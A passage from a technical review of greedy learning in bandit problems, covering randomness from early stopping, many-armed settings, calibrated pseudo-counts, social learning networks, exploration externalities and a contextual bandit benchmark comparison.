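This measure leaves out the losses incurred during learning, because regret is calculated only from the learner's top choice while the learner is still sampling worse answers. Even a doctor who assigned every patient's treatment by coin toss would do well by it. Kang proves that the error falls exponentially even if all the comparisons come from the fixed reference policy. The result therefore shows that a learner can identify the best answer quickly from random data, but it is little evidence on whether a greedy learner can avoid the losses from collecting those data.

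### Randomness from fitting the model

A learner can also vary its actions without any randomness in its objective. In RIE-Greedy, the randomness comes from training the prediction model. Li and colleagues study *boosted trees*, a model built in steps, in which each new decision tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Too many trees would fit accidental patterns in the data, so engineers use *early stopping*. They split the data at random, train on one part, and stop when new trees no longer improve predictions on the other part.

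With two treatments, the first step predicts the same cure rate for both, so the doctor picks one at random. The second step predicts a separate rate for each, so the doctor picks the treatment with the higher rate. Li and colleagues show that when the data is split into equal halves, training reaches the second step if and only if the same treatment does better in both.

Suppose A has cured 60 of 100 patients and B has cured 50 of 100. The two halves disagree in about 15 percent of random splits. When they disagree, the doctor chooses at random, so B has about an 8 percent chance overall of getting the next patient. This is close to the *p-value* of a one-sided test, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good. Thompson sampling also gives B about an 8 percent chance. As evidence against B accumulates, the halves disagree less often and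 B gets fewer patients.

In a simulation with success rates of 55 and 45 percent, RIE-Greedy and Thompson sampling had almost identical regret. But the theoretical match requires many observations of both arms, and it can fail when exploration matters most. If A has cured none of its patients, its cure rate is zero in every half. Once B has enough cures that both halves always include one, B looks better in every split and the doctor never returns to A. Thompson sampling with a uniform prior would still try A occasionally. A treatment that cures 60 percent of patients has a 16 percent chance of curing neither of two warm-up patients, but a longer warm-up makes such a complete failure rare.

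Li and colleagues also tested the method on simulated email marketing, using about 200,000 records of offers to customers whose contracts could be extended. They trained a model on the records and used its predictions as the true response rates. Each simulation began with 1,000 randomly chosen offers.

In a simple version with 18 offers and two facts about each customer, a greedy learner without early stopping did poorly. Early stopping improved its results considerably, but carefully tuned exploration did better. In the full version, with 113 facts about each customer, all the methods performed similarly, including the greedy learner without early stopping. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of customers.

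Early stopping helped more when customers' preferences changed partway through. Old and new data then conflicted, so training stopped earlier and the learner tried more offers. Learners with early stopping adapted faster, and adding explicit exploration gave little or no further benefit. These results may overstate the benefit of early stopping, because the simulation used boosted trees both to generate customers' responses and to learn them.

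In an ordinary exploration scheme, the designer sets the amount of exploration and can usually calculate the probability of each action. In RIE-Greedy, the amount of exploration and these probabilities depend on training choices that engineers make for other reasons. If an engineer averaged the model over many random splits to make it more stable, this would also remove most of the exploration, perhaps without the engineer noticing. Other ways of preventing overfitting may produce no exploration. Li and colleagues point out that ridge regression, which shrinks a linear model's weights towards zero, may leave the ranking of the actions unchanged.

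## Many good options and short horizons

A learner that gets permanently stuck on one option loses little if that option is nearly as good as the best one, or if the series of choices ends before the losses add up. Drug searches and recommendation systems may have thousands of options, and the learner can get stuck on one that is close to the best. Clinical trials and product launches often have a fixed end, which can come before the losses grow large.

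### A hundred options

Suppose a chemist can choose among 100 procedures for making a compound. Each attempt either works or fails. Each procedure's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so about five of the rates exceed 0.95. The chemist tries every procedure once and from then on uses the one with the highest average.

About half the procedures work the first time. The chemist repeats one of these until it fails, then switches to another whose average is still 1, and so abandons poor procedures within a few attempts. As in the two-arm trap, the chemist eventually settles on the procedure whose running average has the highest minimum. With 100 procedures, this is a bad one only if all the good ones are unlucky, whereas with two arms, one unlucky start for the good arm is enough.

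For a procedure with a success rate μ above 0.9, a classical result on random walks gives the chance that its average never falls to 0.9 as

$$\frac{\mu-0.9}{0.1}.$$

This chance is 50 percent for a rate of 0.95. It is zero for rates of 0.9 or less, so the average over all rates from 0 to 1 is 5 percent. The chance that none of the 100 procedures stays above 0.9 is therefore $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent, which leaves the chemist about a 99.4 percent chance of ending up with a procedure that works more than 90 percent of the time. The same calculation gives at least a 92 percent chance of ending up with a rate above 0.95. The chemist may well abandon the best procedure, but one nearly as good usually remains.

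### How many options to consider

The chemist loses about one success by trying out a procedure, whatever its success rate. A procedure with rate μ lasts $1/(1-\mu)$ attempts on average until its first failure, and each attempt yields $1-\mu$ fewer successes on average than a procedure that never fails. The chemist therefore loses about 100 successes while screening 100 procedures. Afterward, the chosen procedure works about 98.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 99.0 percent for the best of the 100.

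A chemist with thousands of procedures could pick a few at random and ignore the rest. The table gives approximate losses over 10,000 attempts, compared with a procedure that never fails.

| Procedures considered | Lost while weeding out | Lost after settling | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 1,200 | 1,210 |
| 100 | 100 | 130 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020) prove the general version in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*. With $k$ arms and yes-or-no rewards, greedy regret averaged over a prior like the chemist's is at most of order $\max(k, T/k)$, up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed number of arms this bound is still linear in $T$, but the loss per round is small if $k$ is large. Regret is lowest, at order $\sqrt T$, when the learner considers about $\sqrt T$ arms.

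No method can achieve regret below order $\sqrt T$ when there are many more than $\sqrt T$ arms. A learner that tries only $\sqrt T$ of them usually misses the best rate by about $1/\sqrt T$ in every round, while one that tries more loses a roughly constant amount on each arm it tries. UCB tries every arm at least once, so its regret is at least of order $k$ unless it is also limited to a random subset.

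Bayati and colleagues also ran simulations over 20,000 rounds. For success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, the table shows regret as a multiple of the regret of a greedy learner that considers only a random subset of arms.

| Method | Yes-or-no rewards, 1,000 arms | Yes-or-no rewards, 3,000 arms | Normal rewards, 1,000 arms | Normal rewards, 3,000 arms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy, all arms | 3.2 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
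| Thompson sampling, all arms | 3.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Thompson sampling, subset | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| UCB, all arms | 17.5 | 26.9 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| UCB, subset | 6.7 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Ignoring most of the arms helped every method and accounted for much of the greedy rule's advantage over ordinary Thompson sampling. With yes-or-no rewards, Thompson sampling on a subset of the arms came close to the greedy rule. It did less well with normal rewards, but in that case its prior didn't match the true distribution.

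### The upper tail of the prior

These results depend on how common very good arms are. Bayati and colleagues describe this with an exponent β, where the chance that an arm's mean is within ε of the maximum is proportional to $\varepsilon^\beta$. The chemist's evenly spread rates have β = 1. If β were 2, with the same constant of proportionality, only one procedure in 400 would have a success rate above 0.95, so a set of 100 would usually contain none. For β of 1 or more, the best possible regret is of order $T^{\beta/(\beta+1)}$, and with yes-or-no rewards a greedy learner reaches this rate by considering only a suitable subset of the arms.

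In *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, Overman and Bayati (2026) varied this exponent, β, in simulations of 5,000 rounds. As β rose from 0.3 to 5, the greedy algorithm's regret rose from 43 to 389 with 50 arms and from 266 to 613 with 400 arms. Having more arms partly makes up for a shortage of good ones.

The guarantee for greedy learning on a subset also depends on the type of reward. A procedure that works 99 percent of the time rarely has a poor run of results, because its results hardly vary. If rewards have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, even an excellent arm often gives poor results early on. The chance that its observed average never falls more than a given margin below its true mean then shrinks as that margin shrinks, and the guarantee weakens from order $\sqrt T$ to order $T^{2/3}$.

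Yes-or-no rewards have the same problem when success is rare. If even the best advertisements get clicks from only 5 percent of viewers, a greedy learner that shows each advertisement once will get no click from 95 percent of the best ones. Once some other advertisement gets a click, the learner never shows the failed ones again. The fast rate therefore applies to problems where the best options almost always succeed, which is rarely true of advertising.

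### Many good options without a prior

Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, remove the assumption that arms come from a prior. If $N_\varepsilon$ of the $K$ arms have means within ε of the best, and $\Delta_k$ is arm $k$'s gap from the best, they prove that greedy regret is at most

$$T e^{-N_\varepsilon \varepsilon^2/2} + 3\varepsilon T + \frac{6K}{\varepsilon} + \sum_k \Delta_k .$$

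The first term covers the case where every near-best arm is unlucky. The second covers settling on an arm up to 3ε worse than the best, and the third and fourth cover trying the other arms. For 10,000 rounds and ε = 0.1, the first term falls below 1 only when there are at least about 1,840 near-best arms. The third term is then over 110,000, although no learner could lose more than 10,000.

The result also applies to choices from a continuous range, such as a dose. The learner divides the range into evenly spaced points and treats each as an arm. Near the top of any smooth curve, a fine grid contains many points that are almost as good as the best. Nearly every such problem has decoys that can still trap the learner, but it usually gets stuck close to the peak. In simulations with three reward curves and 100,000 rounds, greedy learning on a grid of about 1,240 points had lower regret than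 three specialized methods.

Jedor and colleagues also compare upper bounds on the loss, and find that the greedy bound is lower than that of a leading exploring method up to about 12,000 rounds. But at that point the formula in their theorem gives a greedy bound of about 58,000, far above the largest possible loss, so the simulations are better evidence.

### Randomizing among good options

A learner with many arms can also tolerate some randomness. The *annealed softmax* rule that Overman and Bayati study applies the softmax rule from the previous section to each arm's average reward, with an $\eta_t$ that rises over time so that the choices become greedier. In 2017, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that with few arms this kind of rule can have linear regret whatever the schedule for $\eta_t$.

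With many arms, most of the probability that doesn't go to the leader goes to other good arms. Suppose five of the chemist's procedures always keep averages above 0.9, and $\eta_t = 40\ln t$. In round $t$, any procedure with an average below 0.85 is chosen with probability at most $1/(5t^2)$. By round 101, the probability of choosing any such procedure is less than 0.2 percent, and the sum of these probabilities over all later rounds is small. Overman and Bayati prove that regret is then of order $m + T/m$ for $m$ arms, up to logarithmic factors, as under the greedy rule.

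In their simulations with evenly spread success rates, annealed softmax and Thompson sampling had similar regret when there were many arms. With 400 arms and 5,000 rounds, annealed softmax lost 398 successes, about one per arm, and Thompson sampling lost 444. With 20 arms and 50,000 rounds, the greedy rule lost 1,056, annealed softmax 604 and Thompson sampling only 102. When there are only 20 arms, a typical surviving arm is considerably worse than the best one, and the difference adds up over 50,000 rounds.

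Overman and Bayati use the model as an analogy for training language models on problems with automatically checked answers, such as mathematics. These training methods sample several answers and make the correct ones more likely, without tracking uncertainty. A language model that already produces correct answers fairly often resembles a prior with many good arms. Overman and Bayati don't claim that their theorem covers such training.

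### How short is short?

Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, points out that a fixed horizon determines how much learning is worth compared with earning. Information from the last patient in a trial has no value within that trial, and information from the first patient is worth more the longer the trial lasts.

In an example from Jedor and colleagues, two arms succeed 90 and 10 percent of the time. A greedy learner's risk of getting stuck on the worse arm, calculated as in the two-arm trap, is about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.019. The learner therefore loses on average 0.8 × 0.019, or about 0.015, successes per round, plus about one success at the start.

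In a series of 700 rounds, UCB with the bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$ from the first section would try the worse arm roughly 15 times and lose 12 successes as a result. The greedy rule also loses about 12, so UCB overtakes it at around this length. In a series of 10,000 rounds, the greedy rule loses about 150 successes and UCB about 20.

With cure rates of 60 and 40 percent, the same rough calculation gives a crossing at only about 100 patients, because the greedy doctor gets stuck at least a quarter of the time. In the simulated trials of 148 patients, with cure rates of 50 and 30 percent, the greedy rule still beat UCB, but it used posterior means from a uniform prior, which in effect starts each treatment with one cure in two imaginary patients.

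### What imaginary successes do

Zhou and colleagues study how to choose such *pseudo-counts*, the α and β in the score $(S+\alpha)/(N+\beta)$ from the first section. They calculate how the choice affects both the part of regret that grows with time, which comes from runs that get stuck on a worse arm, and the fixed part, which comes from trying arms before dropping them.

Let $p_1$ be the better treatment's cure rate, δ the gap between the two rates, and $D=\alpha-p_1\beta$. The worse treatment's score falls to $p_1$ after about $D/\delta$ patients have received it. Treating each of them with it loses δ cures on average, so the fixed part of the loss is about $D$ cures. With ten imaginary cures in ten patients and true rates of 60 and 40 percent, $D$ is 4, and the doctor drops B after giving it to about 20 patients.

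The other part shrinks exponentially. To knock A out, bad luck first has to use up the imaginary cures. A's results tend to rise above B's level over time, so a long run of bad luck is much less likely than a short one, and each extra unit of $D$ multiplies the risk by a constant factor below one. The same mathematics describes how an insurer's risk of ruin falls with its starting capital. For two arms, the approximate total is

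$$R(T)\approx \frac{T\delta}{2}\,\exp\!\Bigl(-\frac{2D\delta}{p_1(1-p_1)}\Bigr)+D.$$

For cure rates of 60 and 40 percent, each extra unit of $D$ cuts the growing part by about 81 percent. The table uses β = 0, so $D$ equals α.

| Imaginary cures, α | Growing part, 10,000 patients | Fixed part | Total, 10,000 patients | Total, 1,000,000 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 189 | 1 | 190 | 18,900 |
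| 2 | 36 | 2 | 38 | 3,570 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 4 | 5.3 | 131 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.2 |

Regret is still linear in every row, but with eight imaginary cures the part that grows with the number of patients adds only 0.2 over a million patients. The best α is about 4.5 for 10,000 patients and 7.2 for a million, so it grows with the logarithm of the horizon. The formula is most accurate when the pseudo-counts are large and the arms are close. Zhou and colleagues found that their approximation also matched simulations with moderate pseudo-counts.

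By the same formula, pure greed is the best setting only for series shorter than $p_1(1-p_1)/\delta^2$. This limit is six patients for rates of 60 and 40 percent, and about 625 for rates of 51 and 49 percent. In a series this short, the doctor has little chance of telling the treatments apart anyway.

### Comparisons over a fixed horizon

In practice the doctor doesn't know the cure rates needed to choose α and β. Zhou and colleagues substitute current estimates and recalculate whenever the number of trials of the most-used arm has doubled. One version is given the length of the series, and the other uses a target horizon that grows as the series continues. The table gives average regret on 100 random problems with success rates spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.99.

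| Method | Two arms, 1,200 rounds | Five arms, 3,000 rounds | Five arms, 8,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated greedy, known horizon | 4.1 | 17.2 | 23.3 |
| Calibrated greedy, unknown horizon | 4.2 | 18.0 | 25.0 |
| Information-directed sampling | 4.8 | 19.5 | not finished |
| Optimistic Gittins index | 4.8 | 19.3 | 26.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.0 | 24.1 | 30.1 |
| UCB | 21.4 | 114 | 168 |
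| Test all arms, then commit | 25.2 | 128 | 238 |
| Pure greedy | 42.5 | 132 | 347 |

Across all 24 combinations of number of arms, horizon and problem type, calibrated greedy with a known horizon had on average 13.5 percent less regret than the best other method. That method was always either information-directed sampling or the optimistic Gittins index, both of which need far more computation than calibrated greedy. Information-directed sampling weighs the expected loss from an action against how much the action would reveal about which arm is best. The optimistic Gittins index approximates the index from the section on optimal choices.

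The purely greedy method came last in all three columns. The advantage therefore comes from the pseudo-counts, and it does not support acting on plain averages when there are only a few arms.

### Whether pseudo-counts are exploration

Zhou and colleagues emphasize that their rule stays greedy and needs no confidence bounds, random choices or separate testing phase. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead treats optimistic starting values as an implicit exploration bonus and puts them in the same family as UCB. The algebra supports the survey. If $\hat p=S/N$ is an arm's average, then

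$$\frac{S+\alpha}{N+\beta}=\hat p+\frac{\alpha-\beta\hat p}{N+\beta}.$$

The score is thus the estimate plus a bonus that shrinks with the number of trials, as in UCB.

The pseudo-count bonus shrinks faster than UCB's, which shrinks only as fast as the standard error. With α = 4 and β = 0, the pseudo-count bonus for a treatment with a 60 percent cure rate is 0.4 after 10 patients, well above the standard error of 0.15. After 10,000 patients it is 0.0004, far below the standard error of 0.005. The pseudo-counts therefore protect an arm mainly during its first trials, when bad luck distorts its estimate most.

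Whether the rule counts as exploration also depends on why the learner uses those numbers. A doctor who believes that new treatments tend to cure two patients in three can set α to 2 and β to 3 and act greedily on that belief. But Zhou and colleagues require $\alpha\ge p_1\beta$, so every arm starts with a score at least as high as the best arm's true rate. Nobody who knew how success rates vary would expect that of every arm. They also raise α for longer series, although the number of patients still to come affects how much information is worth, not how well a treatment works. The calibrated pseudo-counts are therefore exploration that the designer has built into the starting values.

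Overman and Bayati tested how sensitive greedy learning is to this choice. Their learner gave every untried arm the same starting score, with the weight of one observation, and skipped the initial trial of each arm. With a starting score of 0.5, the first arm to succeed had its score raised to 0.75, and the learner kept using it for a long time whether or not it was a good arm. With a starting score of 0.9, one success raised an arm's score to 0.95, while one failure cut it to 0.45 and the learner moved to an untried arm. The higher starting score removed the problem and, with 200 or more arms and 5,000 rounds, performed better than trying every arm once.

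Real information about individual arms helped much more. When each arm's starting score equalled its true success rate, the greedy learner lost 9.8 over 5,000 rounds with 400 arms. Even with large errors in the starting scores, it lost 177 over 50,000 rounds with 2,000 arms, while Thompson sampling with the same flawed information lost 1,166. With so many arms, even a poor ranking puts some good ones near the top, and a few trials are enough to identify the bad ones ranked alongside them.

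## Groups in which each person acts greedily

A group of people can act like a single greedy learner even if nobody has deliberately adopted the greedy rule. Someone buying a coffee machine reads the reviews, picks the machine that looks best and then posts another review. Few people buy a less promising machine, because doing so would mostly help later customers. Patients who choose their own treatments and scientists who work on whichever theory looks best to them are in the same position. If everyone sees all the earlier results and judges them the same way, the group makes the same choices as a greedy learner and can get stuck in the same way.

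### Information cascades

Economists have another well-known explanation for crowds that go wrong, the *information cascade*, in which people see what others chose but not what those others knew. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, gives the example of a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles and then announces a guess to everybody. The first three people guess red, and the fourth then draws two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles, so their draw and the fourth person's together contain at least as many red marbles as blue. The second guess adds a little more evidence for red. The fourth person therefore guesses red, and so does everybody afterwards, even if the bag is mostly blue.

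If these people showed each other their marbles, they would usually find the right answer. As Banihashem and colleagues point out, a planner who knew what everyone in a cascade knows would only have to act on it. A greedy crowd has already shared all its results, but it lacks data on the better option because nobody is choosing it. Publishing everything therefore doesn't solve the crowd's problem, though it can correct a cascade.

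In laboratory versions of the marble game, groups waste information, much as the theory predicts. But some participants trust their own draw over the earlier guesses, which helps the people after them. A customer who buys and reviews an unpopular product similarly helps other customers who choose greedily.

### Optimists, pessimists and repeat customers

Real customers differ in how they treat uncertainty. In the model of Banihashem and colleagues, an optimist adds $\sqrt{\eta/n}$ to the average rating of a product with $n$ reviews, capping the total at 1, and a pessimist subtracts the same amount. Suppose product A satisfies 60 percent of buyers and product B satisfies 40 percent, and they get the same unlucky start as in the two-arm trap. An optimist with η = 1 still gives A a score of 1, and tries it after B has a few more reviews.

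These optimists give up on A for good after it fails seven times in a row, because its score is then 0.38, below B's average of about 0.4. Such a run has a probability of about 1 in 600, although other unlucky runs can have the same effect. The waits between trials of A also get longer. After five failures, B needs about 450 reviews before an optimist tries A again.

Pessimists subtract most from their estimate of the product with the fewest reviews, so they don't help a neglected product. But a few optimists are enough to help everybody, because the others read their reviews. If each customer is independently an optimist with probability $q$, regret has two parts. The first grows with the number of customers but shrinks exponentially as $\eta$ rises, and it doesn't depend on $q$. The second is of order $\eta/q$ for a fixed gap between the products, so it is ten times as large when only one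 customer in ten is an optimist as when everybody is.

People who choose several times also have a selfish reason to explore. If each of two machines always gave the same result and a customer cared only about the better of two tries, the first customer would try both, and everybody would then know which was better. But *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* proves that when results vary, the group still gets stuck with positive probability if each person makes a fixed number of decisions and each choice has a small cost.

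For example, suppose a customer with a uniform prior is about to make five purchases, and the first seven buyers of A all had bad results. Even four good results in a row would raise A's estimated success rate only to 5/13, or 0.385. If B's estimate stays at 0.4 or above, neither this customer nor any later one has a reason to try A. The proof guarantees a minimum probability of failure, which falls exponentially with the number of decisions per person. How fast the true risk falls is an open question, so groups of frequent buyers may rarely get stuck.

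Economists also study *strategic experimentation*, in which people face the same choice indefinitely and watch each other's results. These people do explore, but each would rather wait for someone else to do it.

### Scientists who hear from fewer colleagues

When everyone acts on the same results, a few bad ones can mislead the whole group at once. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, illustrates this with four medical researchers and a new treatment that may be better or worse than the established one. Work on the established treatment provides no evidence about the new one. The researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two test it.

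The new treatment is better, but each test still has a 40 percent chance of giving a result that counts against it, so both do with probability 0.16. If that happens and the researchers share their results, even the most confident researcher's probability that the new treatment is better falls to 0.46, and nobody tests it again. If that researcher had known only their own result, the probability would have been about 0.56 and the tests would have continued.

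The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the model in 1998. In one version, infinitely many people stand in a line and see only their neighbours' results. Under mild assumptions about their initial beliefs, they all end up choosing the better action, because the probability that bad luck misleads every part of the line is zero. Bala and Goyal then add a "royal family" whose results everybody sees. With positive probability, a run of bad results in that family misleads the whole population permanently.

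Zollman simulated finite groups of scientists choosing between an established treatment, which works half the time, and a new one, which works either 50.1 or 49.9 percent of the time. In each round, every scientist gives 1,000 patients the treatment that currently looks better, then updates by Bayes' rule on the results they can see. A run ends when everybody has gone back to the established treatment or when everybody is more than 99.99 percent sure that the new one is better.

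Zollman ran each network 10,000 times, with the new treatment truly better. Scientists in a ring, who saw only their two neighbours' results, succeeded more often than those in a wheel, a ring plus one member whom everybody sees. A complete network, in which everybody sees everything, succeeded least often but was the fastest when it did. The same trade-off between reliability and speed appeared across all possible networks of three to six scientists. Among six scientists, the chance of success varied only between about 80 and 90 percent, but the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand.

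In a sparse network, bad luck misleads fewer scientists. After results that counted against the new treatment, about four times as many scientists changed treatments in a complete network of six as in the most reliable one. The complete network therefore had fewer people left to gather the data that could correct the mistake.

Stubbornness can have the same benefit. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010), scientists with extreme initial beliefs keep testing a theory after others would have given it up. Combining stubbornness with limited communication works worse than either alone, because the disagreement then lasts too long.

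### When less communication helps

The difference in these simulations is only 0.1 percentage points, so about 46 percent of batches of 1,000 patients point towards the wrong conclusion. If the better treatment works 51 percent of the time and the alternative hypothesis is 49 percent, about 25 percent of batches do. At 52.5 percent, about 5 percent do.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of values. For ten scientists with 1,000 patients each per round, the ring's advantage was less than 2 percentage points at a success rate of 51 percent, and it disappeared at 52.5 percent and above. The advantage was larger with fewer patients per round and smaller with more scientists. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network succeeded 99.12 percent of the time and took 20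 rounds on average, while the ring always succeeded but took 1,977.

Such a long delay can lose more cures than the errors it prevents would. Suppose that, on average, a tenth of the scientists in the ring use the worse treatment during the extra 1,957 rounds. That loses as many cures as everybody using it for 196 rounds. The complete network's extra 0.88 percent risk of failure would take about 22,000 rounds to lose as many on average.

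Rosenstock and colleagues show that the effect matters only when the treatments are hard to tell apart. They don't refute it, since they never found the complete network to be more reliable. They also note that withholding data is an odd remedy where good data are scarce. Scientists could instead require more evidence before rejecting either theory, or keep testing both, and still learn from everyone's results.

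The benefit of limited communication also depends on the scientists being greedy. In Kummerfeld and Zollman's 2016 study of epsilon-greedy learners, those in a ring earned more on average than those in a complete network when they rarely explored, but less when they explored often. More communication also helped in a model where some members tried to push the group towards their own view, because it gave the others more honest data to set against that view.

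Experiments with people provide some evidence that sparse networks do better on difficult searches. Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* concludes that there is no general answer to whether more connections are good or bad.

### Differences in taste

People in a fully connected group can still produce varied data if they want different things. *Diversity and Exploration in Social Learning* (Immorlica, Mao and Tzamos, 2019) studies people who choose among many items, such as restaurants. Each item's value to a person is the sum of a quality that is the same for everybody and a personal taste. Quality has variance $1-\sigma^2$ and taste has variance $\sigma^2$, so people differ more when $\sigma$ is larger. Examining an item costs $c$ and reveals its quality to everybody who comes later. Each person examines items for as long as their own expected benefit exceeds the cost, then picks one.

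If σ is 0, everybody agrees about every item. Once somebody finds one that is good enough, nobody examines another. If σ is 1, other people's experiences are useless and everybody starts from scratch, which gives the lowest average benefit. Between these extremes, somebody occasionally dislikes all the known good items and looks for another, and later people learn its quality. The average benefit over $T$ people is then

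$$\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\;\sqrt{2\ln(1+\sigma^2\ln T)},$$

give or take a constant that depends on $c$. The expression inside the logarithm reflects how many items the group has examined. This number grows only with the logarithm of $T$, because the more good items people know, the less often somebody dislikes them all. The square roots give the approximate quality of the best item among that many.

The best amount of diversity increases with the number of people who will choose. With only a few, little diversity is best, because there is no time to benefit from a wide search. In simulations, a group with σ = 0.75 overtook one with σ = 0.25 after about 1,000 people, but was still behind one with σ = 0.5 after a million.

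In the very long run, less diverse groups do better again, because by then they too have found good items, and their members agree more about quality. This has no practical importance, because the formula, if we ignore its unknown constant, puts a group with σ = 0.25 ahead of one with σ = 0.5 only after more than $10^{1700}$ people.

Immorlica and colleagues get a different answer when a few items are so good that everybody would want them. Suppose each item has a chance of about $1/D$ of carrying an extra value $D$, and examining an item costs at least as much as the expected extra value. Full diversity is then by far the best over a long range of $T$, because people with entirely different tastes keep examining new items for their own reasons until one of them finds an item with the extra value, while more similar people usually stop too soon.

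### Who bears the cost

Exploration can benefit a group and still harm some of its members. Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration as an *externality*, a side effect that future users impose on the current one. They also ask whether a large group of users can harm a smaller one just by adding data.

In their example, an app directs travellers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95 percent of travellers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the remaining 5 percent, 95 percent can reach only the bottom bridge, so one traveller in 400 can reach both. The average rewards on the two bridges differ by $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of travellers, and the app uses a version of UCB.

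When everyone uses the app, it has far more data on the top bridge, so it sends travellers who have a choice over the bottom one to collect more data on it. If only the minority used the app, it would have more data on the bottom bridge and would send them over the top one. The table shows how regret among minority travellers grows with $T$.

| Better bridge | Minority alone | With the majority |
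| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | Stays below a constant | Order $\sqrt T$ |
| Bottom | Order $\sqrt T$ | Stays below a constant |

The majority's data therefore harm the minority if the top bridge is better and help it if the bottom bridge is better. Both effects are small, though. With a million travellers, the gap is 0.001 and 2,500 people have a choice, so the minority can lose at most 2.5 units in total.

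No algorithm avoids the problem completely. If each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, $T$ travellers don't provide enough data to tell reliably which one is better. Any algorithm then has expected minority regret of order $\sqrt T$, even if it ignores the majority's data. Therefore, no algorithm can match the better of the two figures in both rows of the table.

A greedy app would do reasonably well here, because travellers without a choice keep supplying data on both bridges. If rewards are either 0 or 1, a rough calculation suggests it would lose about 1 unit among a million travellers, whichever bridge is better. UCB with the full population loses almost 2.5 units when one bridge is better and almost nothing when the other is.

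Raghavan and colleagues prove a more general result for contexts with small random perturbations, under the same conditions as their theorem that the greedy rule almost matches any other algorithm. The minority regret of a greedy learner that serves everybody is at most $Y$ times that of any other algorithm, plus a small term, whether the other algorithm serves everybody or only the minority. They conclude that the harm from the majority essentially vanishes. But $Y$ is again the batch length, which can be in the millions, so the bound still allows considerable harm over any realistic period.

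### Persuading people to explore

A platform that wants its customers to explore can pay them. Suppose restaurant A's quality is 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability, and restaurant B's is 1 or 0 with equal probability. One visit reveals a restaurant's quality. The first customer goes to A, which has the higher average. If A's quality is 0.3, the next customer tries B. If it is 0.9, nobody tries B, although B has an even chance of being better. A payment worth 0.4 would make up the difference between A's 0.9 and B's average of 0.5.

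Kremer, Mansour and Perry proposed a way to do this without money in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (2014). The platform keeps earlier results secret and only makes recommendations. In the example, it recommends B to the second customer whenever A was bad, and half the time when A was good. A customer who gets this recommendation can work out that A is good with probability 1/3. A is then worth 0.5 on average, the same as B, so the customer has no reason to refuse.

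The third customer is easier to persuade, because a recommendation to visit B may now mean that the second customer liked it. The platform can therefore send the third customer to B whenever A was good and nobody has tried B yet. After three customers, it always knows the quality of both restaurants. The table compares the average quality each customer gets.

| Customer | Platform publishes every result | Platform only recommends |
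| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.775 | 0.69 |
| Each later one | 0.775 | 0.80 |

The second and third customers together lose about 0.19, and it takes eight later customers to make up that loss. The second customer does no better than someone who had never heard of the platform.

Schemes like this usually perform worse than an algorithm that could assign people to options, and Raghavan and colleagues note that the schemes also depend on assumptions about how people behave. The customers have to understand the platform's policy, believe that the platform follows it, and have no other source of information. If the second and third customers could read the first one's review on another website, they would refuse to try B whenever A was good, and B would stay untested.

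## Performance on data and detecting failure

It is hard to check in advance whether a real problem meets the conditions in the theorems, so experiments on data are an important test of the greedy rule. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2021) compared the rule with several exploring methods on 524 datasets, and with one way of coding the results it came close to the best of them. However, these datasets suit the greedy rule in several ways, and it still did badly on some. A learner stuck on a worse action can't detect this from its results, because they match its predictions, but it can check whether it has enough varied data on every action.

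### Turning classification data into bandit problems

Ordinary bandit records show only the outcome of the action taken, so they can't show exactly how a different method would have performed. Bietti and colleagues avoided this problem by using classification data, which include the right answer for every case. A record might list a patient's measurements and the correct diagnosis out of three. In the bandit version, the learner sees the measurements, names a diagnosis and finds out only whether it was right. If it was wrong, the learner doesn't find out which of the other two was correct.

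Of the datasets, 516 come from OpenML, a public collection, and have a single right answer for each case. They include medical, genetic, text and sensor data. The other eight allow several right answers or partly right ones. All the methods used linear models and updated them after each case. Bietti and colleagues chose most of each method's settings on 200 of the datasets and used the rest for the main comparison.

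The competing algorithms explore in different ways. RegCB is optimistic, like UCB, and chooses the action with the best plausible result. Cover-NU trains several policies, pushing each toward actions the others rarely choose, and picks among their choices. Cover also makes some choices completely at random, as does epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.02. Bag-greedy approximates Thompson sampling by training several models on random resamples of the data.

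The table covers 317 datasets that were not used to choose the settings. It shows the number of datasets on which the greedy rule made significantly fewer errors than each competing method, and the number on which it made significantly more, for two ways of coding the loss for right and wrong answers.

| Rival | Costs −1 and 0: greedy better | Costs −1 and 0: greedy worse | Costs 0 and 1: greedy better | Costs 0 and 1: greedy worse |
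| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RegCB, optimistic | 6 | 16 | 5 | 67 |
| Cover-NU | 39 | 30 | 34 | 49 |
| Bag-greedy | 63 | 16 | 71 | 36 |
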